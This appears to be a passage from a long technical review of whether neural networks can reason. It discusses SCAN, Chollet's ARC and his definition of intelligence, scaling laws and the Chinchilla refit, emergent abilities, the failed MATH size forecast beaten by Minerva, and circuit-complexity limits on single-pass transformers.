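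The networks failed on longer sequences partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni supplied the correct length, the best variant's score rose from 20.8 to 60.2 percent, but it still fell steadily as the sequences got longer. This failure matters more for reasoning than the failure with "jump", because a proof or a plan may need more steps than any example in the training data.

To test whether the problem also occurred in natural language, they trained a network to translate short English sentences into French and included the sentence "I am daxy", with its invented adjective, 1,000 times. The network then correctly translated only one of eight new sentences containing "daxy". It translated all eight correctly when the adjective was "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions in the training data.

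*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Loula, Baroni and Lake accepted some criticism of the first tests and designed new ones that only rearranged words the networks already knew well. They found considerably more generalization, but still concluded that the networks had not learned the rules. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks later did better than recurrent ones, although their errors were not systematic. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported a large improvement from a network that processed word order separately from word meaning.

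These improvements came from new designs, not larger networks, but nobody had tried very large ones. The largest networks in the original experiment had roughly five million parameters, less than a tenth as many as AlexNet, and were trained on no language except SCAN. The experiment is good evidence that small networks trained from scratch do not find the rules, but it provides little evidence about large ones already trained on a great deal of text. A better score on "jump" from a standard network would have counted against the claim that networks cannot recombine. In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported such a result themselves, after training a standard network on a long series of small tasks with changing word meanings, as they had suggested in the original paper.

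### The cost of covering every combination

If networks can only fill in gaps between their training examples, the amount of data they need depends on the number of possible combinations. A problem with 10 steps and 10 options at each step has 10 billion possible paths, about half the number of tokens in the text collection used by Kaplan and colleagues. With 20 steps there are 10^20 paths, and no collection could contain even a small share of them. A learner that mastered each step separately would need to know only 200 options for the 20-step problem.

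Chollet argued most directly that more compute and data would not be enough. For most tasks, he wrote in his Keras post, there is "no corresponding practically-sized deep neural network", or there is one but training cannot find it, or the data to train it do not exist. He argued that more layers and more data would relieve these problems only superficially. Even with millions of descriptions of software products, each paired with the code engineers had written for it, nobody could train a network to read a new description and produce the code. He considered programming, the scientific method and long-term planning out of reach "no matter how much data you throw at them".

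Chollet's argument combines claims about what a network can represent, what training can find and how large a network can practically be. He gave no date or parameter count for the claim about size, so nobody could say how much larger a network would have to be for its failure to confirm the argument.

The software example was a fair test, though, and networks have since passed it. The SCAN results were already a hint that networks might need less data than the simple calculation implies. The networks tested were far from systematic, but when every word was familiar, they needed to train on only a small share of the combinations. Even a new word took dozens of examples, not thousands. If such partial recombination works on real problems, the data needed may grow with the number of parts rather than the number of combinations. The networks' failure on longer sequences was a reason to doubt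 this.

Marcus also named tasks that would show progress, including answering open questions about any video, learning one shooting game faster after mastering another, and having a robot build IKEA shelves from the instructions. Another was answering questions that people can answer without training, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. As far as Marcus knew, nobody had even tried to answer such questions with deep learning.

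### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that a network that passed such tests would not be intelligent if it passed only because it had trained on an enormous number of similar cases. Developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a given task by using unlimited training data or building in enough knowledge. Chess skill is a sign of intelligence in people because they must use general abilities to learn to play well, whereas a chess program may have no other ability.

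Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, over some range of tasks. In simplified form:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (value of the skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows before it starts, and experience is the information it gets from practice. Generalization difficulty measures how much of a good solution the system could not have obtained by fitting its training examples alone. It is zero when the simplest program that does best in training also handles the test. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill at a new game, the one that needed two hours of practice is more intelligent than the one that needed a thousand.

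Chollet's definition shifts the dispute from what a network can do to how much experience it needs to learn to do it. Under this definition, a network could prove a theorem and still count as unintelligent if it needed too many examples. The number of examples needn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a network will ever prove the theorem, and Chollet acknowledged that skill is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. Chollet offered the definition as a useful one, not the only valid one. No score on an ordinary benchmark could refute the claim that networks lack intelligence in this sense. Refuting it would take a system that learned new tasks from about as little experience as people need.

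### How the ARC puzzles work

Chollet designed the grid puzzles of ARC to measure this efficiency. ARC has 400 puzzles for training and 600 for evaluation, 200 of which are secret. Each puzzle comes with 3.3 example pairs on average. In one puzzle the solver has to complete a symmetrical pattern, and in another the solver has to extend a diagonal line that bounces off a red obstacle.

The solver chooses the height and width of the answer grid and the colour of each cell, and has three attempts to get every cell right. With 10 colours, a typical grid of 9 by 10 cells can be filled in 10^90 ways, so guessing is useless.

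Three features of the design make it hard to prepare a system for the puzzles in advance. Every puzzle has its own rule, so practice on one gives limited help with another. People wrote most of the puzzles by hand, because if a program had generated them, a developer could work out that program. The puzzles also assume only knowledge that psychologists think people have from birth or soon after. This includes the ideas that objects hold together and persist, that some objects pursue goals, that small numbers can be compared and added, and that shapes can be rotated, reflected or placed inside one another. The puzzles use no words, arrows or pictures of real things.

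Each puzzle could be solved by at least one of three people with high IQs, and most test-takers seemed to solve the majority on their first try, but Chollet had not yet collected enough data on human performance for proper statistics. No existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, appeared able to make progress on the test. Chollet expected the solution to be a program that searched for other programs by combining basic operations, such as "rotate" and "count", until one combination reproduced all the examples.

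Chollet called the hopes for ARC highly speculative and warned that it might contain shortcuts. Success on the secret puzzles would have refuted the view that deep learning could not do this kind of reasoning if the network had little relevant training, but not, by Chollet's standard, if it had first trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles. That ambiguity remained when reasoning models came close to the maximum score on the original test. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether their high scores reflect the robust competence the test was meant to measure.

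### The case for scale

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew the opposite conclusion from the history of the field in his March 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and general methods that could use more computation overtook these programs. In chess, a program using deep search defeated the world champion in 1997, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He considered search and learning to be the two methods that keep improving with more computation.

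If Sutton was right, the extra structure that Marcus, Lake and Bengio wanted would help for a few years and then hold back progress. The history he drew on was not only about perception, since chess and Go also require long chains of dependent steps. But a game has exact rules, which let a program try millions of moves and determine who won, and most reasoning outside mathematics and programming has no such rules. Successful networks also had built-in assumptions, such as convolution, and the shortcuts in ResNet came from people diagnosing what was going wrong. Sutton did not say how much computation reasoning would take, so he could be right that more computation would help even if reasoning required more than was practical. A hand-built system that kept its lead while general methods received far more computation would have been evidence against his argument.

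The scaling hypothesis went further, predicting that networks would acquire reasoning simply by growing. In 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen gave a well-known account of how this would happen. In his account, a network that predicts text first learns which letters and words are common, because this removes most of its error. Next it learns grammar, and then facts. Eventually most of its remaining error comes from words that only someone who had followed the argument could predict, such as the name of the culprit at the end of a detective story. It can then reduce its error further only by learning something that works like reasoning.

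In theory, this also answers the objection about recombination. A large collection of text contains millions of small tasks, so a network that stored every combination separately would need far more parameters than one that learned the common rule. But those final words are rare, and they contribute so little to the average error that a network might improve for a long time without learning to predict them. If reasoning scores had stayed flat while pretraining loss kept falling over many increases in size, that would have been strong evidence against the hypothesis.

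### What 25 experts disagreed about

In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts for 30 to 60 minutes each. She asked what kept deep learning from performing like an average adult on the cognitive tasks that matter for the economy. Fifteen of the experts worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science, and the rest were mostly philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and mathematicians.

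The experts named 40 limitations, some of which overlap. All the experts considered deep learning useful. Optimists thought it might already contain the core of intelligence, and that reasoning and planning could emerge from larger networks. One was sure that existing techniques would work if given as much compute as evolution had used. Pessimists thought essential insights were missing. They considered scaling infeasible or inefficient because each new ability would take a disproportionate amount of extra data.

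Cremer then looked for questions that both sides used to support their views, and found five.

| Disputed question | Optimistic reading | Pessimistic reading |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction: do networks form abstract concepts effectively? | They do, without people supplying the concepts | They do not, and this limits them |
| Generalization: is success on new data a reason for optimism? | Networks do impressively well on data they have not seen | The new data are too much like the old |
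| Explanatory models: does intelligence need compact causal models, and can networks learn them? | Networks can learn them or do without them | They are essential and require new methods |
| Emergence of planning: will complex environments be enough to produce it? | It may appear with enough scale | Scale alone is unlikely to produce it |
| Intervention: must a system learn by acting on the real world? | Networks can learn this way, or from enough data without it | Learning from recorded data cannot replace it |

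The interviews show why the experts disagreed but not how many held each view. Cremer chose the experts for the variety of their arguments, and one person conducted and coded all the interviews. The interviews also ended a few months before OpenAI released GPT-3, the first very large language model to attract wide attention.

In *Artificial Canaries*, a chapter first published in 2021, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) turned the 40 limitations into milestones and mapped which ones might depend on others. The three that seemed to unlock the most others were variable binding, flexible memory and the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as another person's intentions. Variable binding is the ability to keep a place open in a rule and let anything fill it. A system with this ability can learn "x twice" once and apply it to any verb, which the networks had failed to do with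 "jump". Cremer and Whittlestone guessed that grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation all depend on variable binding. The two drew the map alone, as an illustration, so it is a set of guesses. Later progress could still contradict the order it implies, for example if a network became good at mathematics while it still failed simple tests of variable binding.

To settle the dispute, Cremer also suggested that pessimists name tasks whose solution would make them more optimistic, and that optimists try to solve them with deep learning.

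## 2020 to 2022: scaling laws and forecasts of the size that reasoning would need

Chollet had argued that no network of practical size could handle most reasoning tasks, but he gave no testable number. From 2020, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind fitted formulas that predict a network's loss from its size, data and compute. Others then estimated how large a network would have to be to reason. Their estimates ranged from a few trillion parameters to 10^35, and the highest proved wrong within fifteen months.

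### A million times more compute to halve the loss

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When only one resource was scarce, the loss fell as a power of that resource:

loss ∝ parameters^(−0.076)

loss ∝ training tokens^(−0.095)

loss ∝ training compute^(−0.050)

The compute law assumes that developers choose the best network size for each compute budget. Loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050, so halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. A tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by only 11 percent. At the growth rate that Epoch AI measured, 4.4-fold a year, a millionfold increase takes a little over nine years.

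Halving the loss is a large improvement, though. If the loss falls from 4 to 2, the typical probability that the network assigns to the correct next token rises from about 2 percent to about 14 percent.

The shape of the network hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth 40-fold at a fixed number of parameters, and the loss changed by a few percent at most. They also tested the networks, which were trained on web pages, on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia. The loss there was higher by a roughly constant amount, so it fell along with the loss on web pages. This gave some reason to hope that scale would help with unfamiliar material, although books and web pages are fairly similar.

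### Splitting the loss into three parts

The power laws of Kaplan and colleagues have no floor. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, fitted a formula that has one to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the model that DeepMind built to test its conclusions, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

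A/N^α = 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 ≈ 0.083

B/D^β = 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 0.163

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. The extra parameters lower the loss by 0.03, but the smaller training set raises it by 0.09.

The formula also changes what the millionfold figure means. Half of Chinchilla's loss would be 0.97, which is below the constant E, so no amount of compute could reach it. But if network size and data grow in balance, the part of the loss above the constant falls as compute^(−0.15), and halving that part takes only about 90 times the compute. Over the range researchers had tested, both formulas describe much the same improvement. The amount of compute that further progress seems to need therefore depends a good deal on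 which quantity someone wants to halve.

The two teams disagreed more seriously about how to use additional compute. With ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the network 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both about 3.2-fold. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the difference partly to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made during training, which developers lower gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule for all their networks and used losses measured partway through as the results of shorter runs. Runs planned to be short would have done better than those measurements suggested. Most of Kaplan and colleagues' networks were also very small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

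DeepMind's own fit had an error too. Two of its three methods implied about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, but the published formula implied about 70. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the original results, which they recovered from the position and colour of dots in a chart. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which DeepMind's researchers confirmed. They also found that rounding an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the published version worse. The table applies both versions of the formula to Chinchilla.

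| | Published formula | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |
| Compute needed to halve the loss above the constant | 90 times | 50 times |

The totals are almost the same, but the part that more scale could remove shrinks from 0.25 to 0.16. Good predictions within the tested range therefore don't guarantee a good estimate of the floor. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training, evaluation and curve fitting can significantly change the conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to check their findings.

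The rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes loss for a given training budget, but developers do not always follow it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they exceed it to get small models that take little compute to run.

### Images, video and mathematics

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found that loss followed a power law plus a constant on mathematics problems, as it did on images and video. They trained nearly identical transformers to predict the next pixel, the next piece of a video frame or the next character of an answer. If reasoning were a different kind of problem from perception, it might have had a different kind of scaling law.

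The compute exponent for mathematics was 0.17, so halving the loss above the constant took about 60 times the compute. For images it ranged from 0.19 at a resolution of 8 × 8 pixels to 0.10 at 32 × 32, and for video it was 0.14. On this evidence, models improved as readily at mathematics as at perception. But a program had generated the mathematics problems from templates for arithmetic, algebra, calculus and similar topics, and could supply as many new examples as training needed. Competition problems, which require a student to find an approach, are far scarcer and more varied.

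Henighan and colleagues used the program to test the objection that networks only fill in gaps between examples. It has a difficulty setting, which they kept between 3 and 10 for training and varied from 1 to 19 for testing. Larger networks did better on problems harder than any in training. However, small and large networks with the same loss on the training problems did about equally well on the harder ones. Size helped only by improving performance on familiar problems, and the researchers concluded that it brought no benefit to "strong generalization". The result partly supports both sides of the earlier dispute, since the networks showed no special ability to go beyond their examples, as the sceptics had said, but the gains on familiar problems did carry over to unfamiliar ones.

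A fitted curve that levels off above zero does not prove that the remaining errors are unavoidable. In the mathematics results, the curves levelled off at a loss of 0.14 in one fit and 0.28 in another, although a perfect solver would have a loss of zero.

Performance on a task can keep improving even when the loss is close to a real floor. Henighan and colleagues trained networks to predict the pixels of small images, then trained them further to classify ImageNet photographs. Beyond about 10 million parameters, the networks' pixel predictions were close to the floor and barely improved, but their classification error kept falling along the same power law. Much of what matters for recognizing an object apparently lies in the last small improvements in pixel prediction, much as Gwern Branwen had supposed about reasoning and the prediction of text.

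The laws cannot all hold indefinitely. One predicts loss from compute, and another gives the lowest loss possible with a given amount of data. If both continue far enough, the loss predicted from compute falls below the minimum that the data allow, so at least one must stop holding before then. Kaplan and colleagues noticed this for language, and Henighan and colleagues later found it for images.

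For several years nobody could explain the values of the exponents. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponent for data from two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the network sees more of the preceding text. The predictions closely matched measurements on two collections of text. If the derivation is right, the exponent depends on the training data, and a forecast that extrapolates the scaling law assumes that developers will keep using the same kind of data.

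### Why scores jump while loss falls smoothly

People care about what a model can do, but its scores on tasks often rose much less smoothly than its loss fell. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, and at 13 billion the score rose sharply. Addition and subtraction with four or five digits required 175 billion parameters. If abilities appear this way, nobody can forecast them by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

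A jump can come from the way people score the test. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, a single error makes it wrong, and the model gets each step right with the same probability:

| Chance of getting one step right (percent) | Chance of a correct answer (percent) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 |
| 80 | 11 |
| 90 | 35 |
| 95 | 60 |
| 99 | 90 |

As the model's accuracy on each step rises from 50 to 80 percent, its overall score hardly moves. Modest further gains then raise the score quickly, so a smooth improvement in the underlying skill looks like a sudden new ability.

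Wei and colleagues found some support for this explanation. On six tasks where scores had jumped, they measured the loss on the correct answers and saw it fall even among small models whose scores were no better than chance. But they thought the explanation incomplete, since scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests, where the model doesn't have to produce a long exact answer.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric accounts for most of the reported jumps in ability. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the sharp jumps became smooth curves. They also produced artificial jumps in image networks, which nobody thought had emergent abilities, by scoring them harshly. Their argument also applies to multiple-choice questions, because a model gets no credit for the correct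 option until it ranks that option first, even if the probability it gives that option has been rising.

I think the two positions are closer than the titles suggest.

A proof with one wrong step is still wrong, so the jump in correct answers is real for anyone who needs them, but it surprises only forecasters who track the wrong measure. Forecasting the jump requires a finer measure, enough test questions to detect small changes, and a way to convert the finer measure into the share of correct answers. That conversion is hard to work out in advance for a new task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that as loss falls, accuracy improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few. The researchers trained a network to predict accuracy on 66 tasks from a model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Its predictions were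 off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula.

In one case described by Wei and colleagues, failure at every model size that anyone had tried proved to be weak evidence of a limit. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example, neither GPT-3, even with 175 billion parameters, nor Chinchilla did better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design and objective, then scored well above chance with 540 billion parameters.

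### Forecasts from the cost of compute

Under a power law, each halving of the error multiplies the compute needed by the same factor. If one halving takes 90 times the compute, two take 8,100 times. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Neil Thompson and colleagues used this kind of arithmetic to argue that the need for computing power would soon hold back many applications and put important benchmark milestones out of reach, particularly because hardware was improving more slowly than before.

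The warning applied to perception as well as reasoning, and only "if current trajectories hold". Thompson and colleagues expected the cost to push researchers towards more efficient methods, and that happened. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods kept halving the compute needed for a given level of language performance. So the forecast was right that existing methods would stall on existing budgets, but researchers improved the methods and developers spent far more than before.

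Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train a model that could transform the economy. She used biological reference points, ranging from the computation a brain performs while a person grows up to the computation performed by all the nervous systems in evolution. She then used projections of spending and hardware prices to estimate when someone could afford the training run. The reference points are many orders of magnitude apart, so the answer depends heavily on how much weight each one gets.

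Daniel Dewey drew on Cotra's work for a shorter calculation, *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021). Its steps are simple enough to follow in full:

- A future project might spend 1 billion to 100 billion dollars on a training run. The upper figure is comparable to the Manhattan and Apollo projects as a share of the economy.
- A dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020 and might buy 10^19 to 10^23 within 20 to 50 years. The largest runs could then use 10^28 to 10^34 FLOP.
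- The brain performs the equivalent of roughly 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. At about 10 operations per parameter, a network that did this much work in one pass would have 10^12 to 10^16 parameters.
- A network trained economically has to be about twice as large as one trained until it stops improving, which gives 2 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^16 parameters.

Dewey offered this range as an upper bound for anything a person can do in a second, and expected many abilities to need far less. He concluded that training runs in the foreseeable future had a reasonable chance of producing models that match people on all but the tasks that are hardest to train for. By mid-2022 he was warning that the calculation did not account for Chinchilla.

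For reasoning, the weakest part of the case for this bound is the move from one second of brain activity to a long argument. Dewey considered it a reasonable bet that a second of brain activity is a complete cognitive step, which a system can repeat on its own earlier results to build a chain of reasoning. If so, the network only needs to be large enough for one step, and longer problems take more repetitions instead of more parameters. The bound fails if errors accumulate from step to step, or if some insights don't break down into one-second pieces.

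### The forecast of 10^35 parameters

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) forecast the model size needed to reach a specific score on MATH. The dataset has 12,500 problems from American high school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. A program checks only the final answer, which must match exactly. Six university students each tried 20 problems, with an hour to work and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 40 percent right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90 percent.

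The models did much worse. Hendrycks and colleagues trained four sizes of GPT-2 on a large set of exercises and then on the MATH training problems. Accuracy rose from 5.4 percent at 0.1 billion parameters to 6.9 percent at 1.5 billion. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, got 5.2 percent when given eight examples but none of this training. They estimated that if accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of size, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40 percent. They called this impractical and said that the field would need new algorithms.

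One can reproduce the estimate from the smallest and largest GPT-2 models alone. The largest is 15 times the size of the smallest and scored 1.5 points higher, a gain of about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, gaining the remaining 33 points would take 26 more tenfold increases, from 1.5 × 10^9 parameters to about 10^35. Training a network of that size on 20 tokens per parameter would use about 10^72 FLOP, while the largest project Dewey imagined would have 10^34.

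This estimate is imprecise because it depends on a gain of only 1.5 points. With 5,000 problems, sampling error means that the true gain could be as small as 0.6 points or as large as 2.4, and the same calculation would then give anything from about 10^25 parameters to more than 10^75. Every size in that range is impractical, so sampling error does not change the conclusion. The conclusion might be wrong, however, if the trend is not a straight line. When a problem takes many steps and each must be right, scores can stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply.

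### What happened by June 2022

Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on the MATH benchmark, commissioned professional forecasters in 2021 to predict progress on several benchmarks. Hoffmann and colleagues report that, on average, 73 forecasters predicted a score of 57.1 percent for June 2022 and 63.4 percent for June 2023 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent in March 2022. The forecasts for MATH were further off.

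*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, June 2022) presented Google's Minerva. The team further trained PaLM models of three sizes on scientific papers and on web pages containing mathematics, with the formulas intact. The prompt included four problems with worked solutions, and Minerva wrote out its own steps before each answer. In a further test, Minerva solved each problem many times and submitted its most common answer.

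| Parameters | PaLM, one answer (percent correct) | Minerva, one answer (percent correct) | Minerva, most common answer (percent correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5 | 14.1 | 25.4 |
| 62 billion | 4.4 | 27.6 | 43.4 |
| 540 billion | 8.8 | 33.6 | 50.3 |

The 62-billion-parameter model passed the 40 percent mark with a network more than 10^24 times smaller than the forecast required.

Lewkowycz and colleagues checked whether the models had simply memorized the test. They took 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved with high agreement between its answers, searched the mathematical web pages for them, and found none. Changing the wording or the numbers in 20 problems produced no clear drop in accuracy. But a program graded only the final answers, so answers reached by faulty reasoning could count as correct. The researchers checked by hand and found faulty reasoning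 behind about 8 percent of the model's correct answers overall and 30 percent on the hardest problems. The scores therefore overstate its reasoning somewhat, but not by nearly enough to make the forecast correct.

### Which assumptions failed

The forecast assumed that the training data would stay the same, but better data produced the largest gain in the table. Further training on technical text raised the largest model's accuracy from 8.8 to 33.6 percent. This training used 26 billion tokens and, by the usual rule, about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 3 percent of the compute already used to train PaLM. Hendrycks and colleagues had themselves already found that a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters, after training on their mathematics exercises, did about as well on MATH as a GPT-3 model 130 times larger without that training.

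The forecast was also based on one answer per problem. Sampling 64 answers to each problem from the largest Minerva model and taking the most common one raised its score by another 17 points, because correct answers agree with one another more often than wrong ones do. This required no extra training but multiplied the inference compute by 64.

The effect of written steps on the MATH scores is harder to measure, because Lewkowycz and colleagues prompted Minerva to write them for every score in the table. When Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier made the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 write steps before answering, its accuracy fell from 6.9 to 5.3 percent, apparently because an early mistake led to errors in everything after it. They expected the steps to become useful once models made fewer such mistakes. Wei and colleagues later reported that written steps began to help with mathematical word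 problems only at around 100 billion parameters, so an experiment on a model as small as GPT-2 could not have revealed the benefit.

But the table does not show that size alone would have been enough. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and scored only 8.8 percent. If its scores had kept rising at the same rate with the logarithm of size, reaching 40 percent would have taken about 10^19 parameters, which is 16 orders of magnitude below the original forecast but still far beyond any practical size. Hendrycks and colleagues were therefore right that enlarging the models of 2021 without other changes would not solve MATH in practice, but they overestimated how much would have to change. Minerva used the same kind of network and training objective as PaLM and differed mainly in its better dataset.

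The failure of the MATH forecast doesn't discredit extrapolation in general. Hoffmann and colleagues used runs of up to 16 billion parameters to correctly predict that a 70-billion-parameter model would beat Gopher. They extrapolated a smooth measure, loss, by a modest factor and kept the training method unchanged. The MATH forecast extrapolated scores close to zero across 26 orders of magnitude in model size, based on models that spanned little more than one order of magnitude. An optimistic forecast that extrapolated that far would be equally weak.

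When the 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva tried each problem 256 times, it got at least one correct answer on 84.5 percent of the problems. Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the figure would still be above 68 percent if correct answers reached through bad reasoning were excluded. A network of practical size could therefore already produce sound solutions to most of these problems, but not reliably on the first try.

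## 2020 to 2026: what a fixed network can compute in one pass, and what written steps add

Every Minerva score relied on steps that the model wrote out before its answer. By 2024, theorists had shown that a transformer that answers at once can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence, however long the question is, and that written steps remove this restriction. Trained models still made mistakes on problems well within the limits that the theorems set.

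### The same number of layers for every question

A transformer turns each input token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). In each layer, an operation called attention compares each token with the tokens before it, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds a weighted average of the earlier tokens' lists to the token's own. A small network then processes each list separately.

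Within a transformer layer, no token's result depends on another token's result from that layer, so chips can process all the tokens at once. The recurrent networks in the SCAN experiment had to read a command word by word, which made them slow to train on large collections of text. But the transformer's design also limits it, because the longest chain of dependent operations doesn't grow with the question. A longer question gets more arithmetic in total, spread over more tokens. A 96-layer model still applies 96 layers whether the question has ten tokens or ten thousand.

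*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) works out what this implies by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a set of gates joined by wires, without loops. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. With a threshold of three, for example, it outputs 1 for the inputs 10110 and 0 for 10100. The class TC0 contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve if, as the input gets longer, the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length and the longest path through the circuit does not grow at all.

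Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass. They assumed that for an input of n tokens, each number inside the network has about log n bits of precision. That is enough to identify any position in the input but not to store the whole input. Log n is 11 for GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens and about 20 for a million tokens, while real networks use 16 or 32 bits.

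The result depends heavily on the assumed numerical precision. Earlier work had proved that transformers with infinite precision can compute anything a computer can. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024) showed that with only a constant number of bits, a single pass falls into a smaller class, AC0, whose circuits cannot even decide whether most of the bits in a long string are 1.

TC0 circuits can sort a list, add a long column of numbers, and multiply or divide numbers with thousands of digits. But they seem unable to follow a long process in which each stage depends on the one before.

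### Tracking five objects

Take five objects in a row and swap two of them at a time:

| Positions swapped | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 and 4 | B E D C A |
| 1 and 5 | A E D C B |

A person working alone would update the row after each swap, so a thousand swaps would take a thousand steps. A team could finish sooner if one member combined the first two swaps into a single rearrangement while another combined the next two, and so on. The team would then merge the results in pairs until one rearrangement remained. Each round halves the number of rearrangements left, so a thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20.

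The number of rounds still grows slowly with the length of the series, while the number of layers in a given transformer is fixed. NC1 is the class of problems that circuits can solve when every gate has at most two inputs and the depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. Threshold circuits of constant depth can track four objects, but nobody has found such circuits for five. If TC0 and NC1 are different, none exist, and a fixed transformer must fail in a single pass once the series is long enough.

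However, "long enough" may be very long. Five objects have only 120 arrangements, so there are 14,400 possible pairs, and a modest network could store the result of combining each one. If a 96-layer transformer spent four layers on each round of combining pairs, it could complete 24 rounds, enough for almost 17 million swaps. The theorem's limit therefore doesn't matter in practice for this problem. Bingbin Liu and colleagues (2023) proved that similar shortcuts exist for a wide range of tracking problems. They also trained transformers that learned shortcuts, but the shortcuts were brittle on sequences unlike the training data.

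A limited number of layers could matter much sooner on other problems, such as deciding whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and if-then rules. Each deduction may depend on the previous one, and nobody knows how to reduce a long chain of deductions to a few parallel rounds.

### Which of these limits are proved

Most of the statements about what a single pass cannot do rest on conjectures. The table assumes precision of about log n bits.

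| Task that a single pass cannot solve for all lengths | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|
| Tracking five objects | TC0 ≠ NC1, unproved |
| Deciding what follows from if-then rules | TC0 ≠ P, unproved |
| Deciding whether a logical formula can be true (SAT) | TC0 ≠ NP, unproved |
| General planning | Proved |

P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the input length, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check that fast. The planning claim needs no conjecture. General planning can require a great deal of memory, while a computer can evaluate the circuits Merrill and Sabharwal use with very little, and theorists proved in the 1960s that this much more memory lets a computer solve more problems. The claim about five objects also needs no conjecture if each number has only a constant number of bits, because AC0 is provably smaller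 than NC1.

The conjectures were still open at the start of December 2026, after a year in which AI had settled several famous questions in the field. In April, Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) listed a proof that some problem in NEXP lies outside TC0 as a big open problem. NEXP is the enormous class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. It includes tracking five objects, so a proof that constant-depth threshold circuits cannot do this would settle the NEXP question too. On 10 August, the web page *TC0 wires* still listed a bound that would separate TC0 from NC1 as unproved. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an October catalogue, lists dozens of new results in theoretical computer science by an OpenAI model, but none of the titles concerns this separation.

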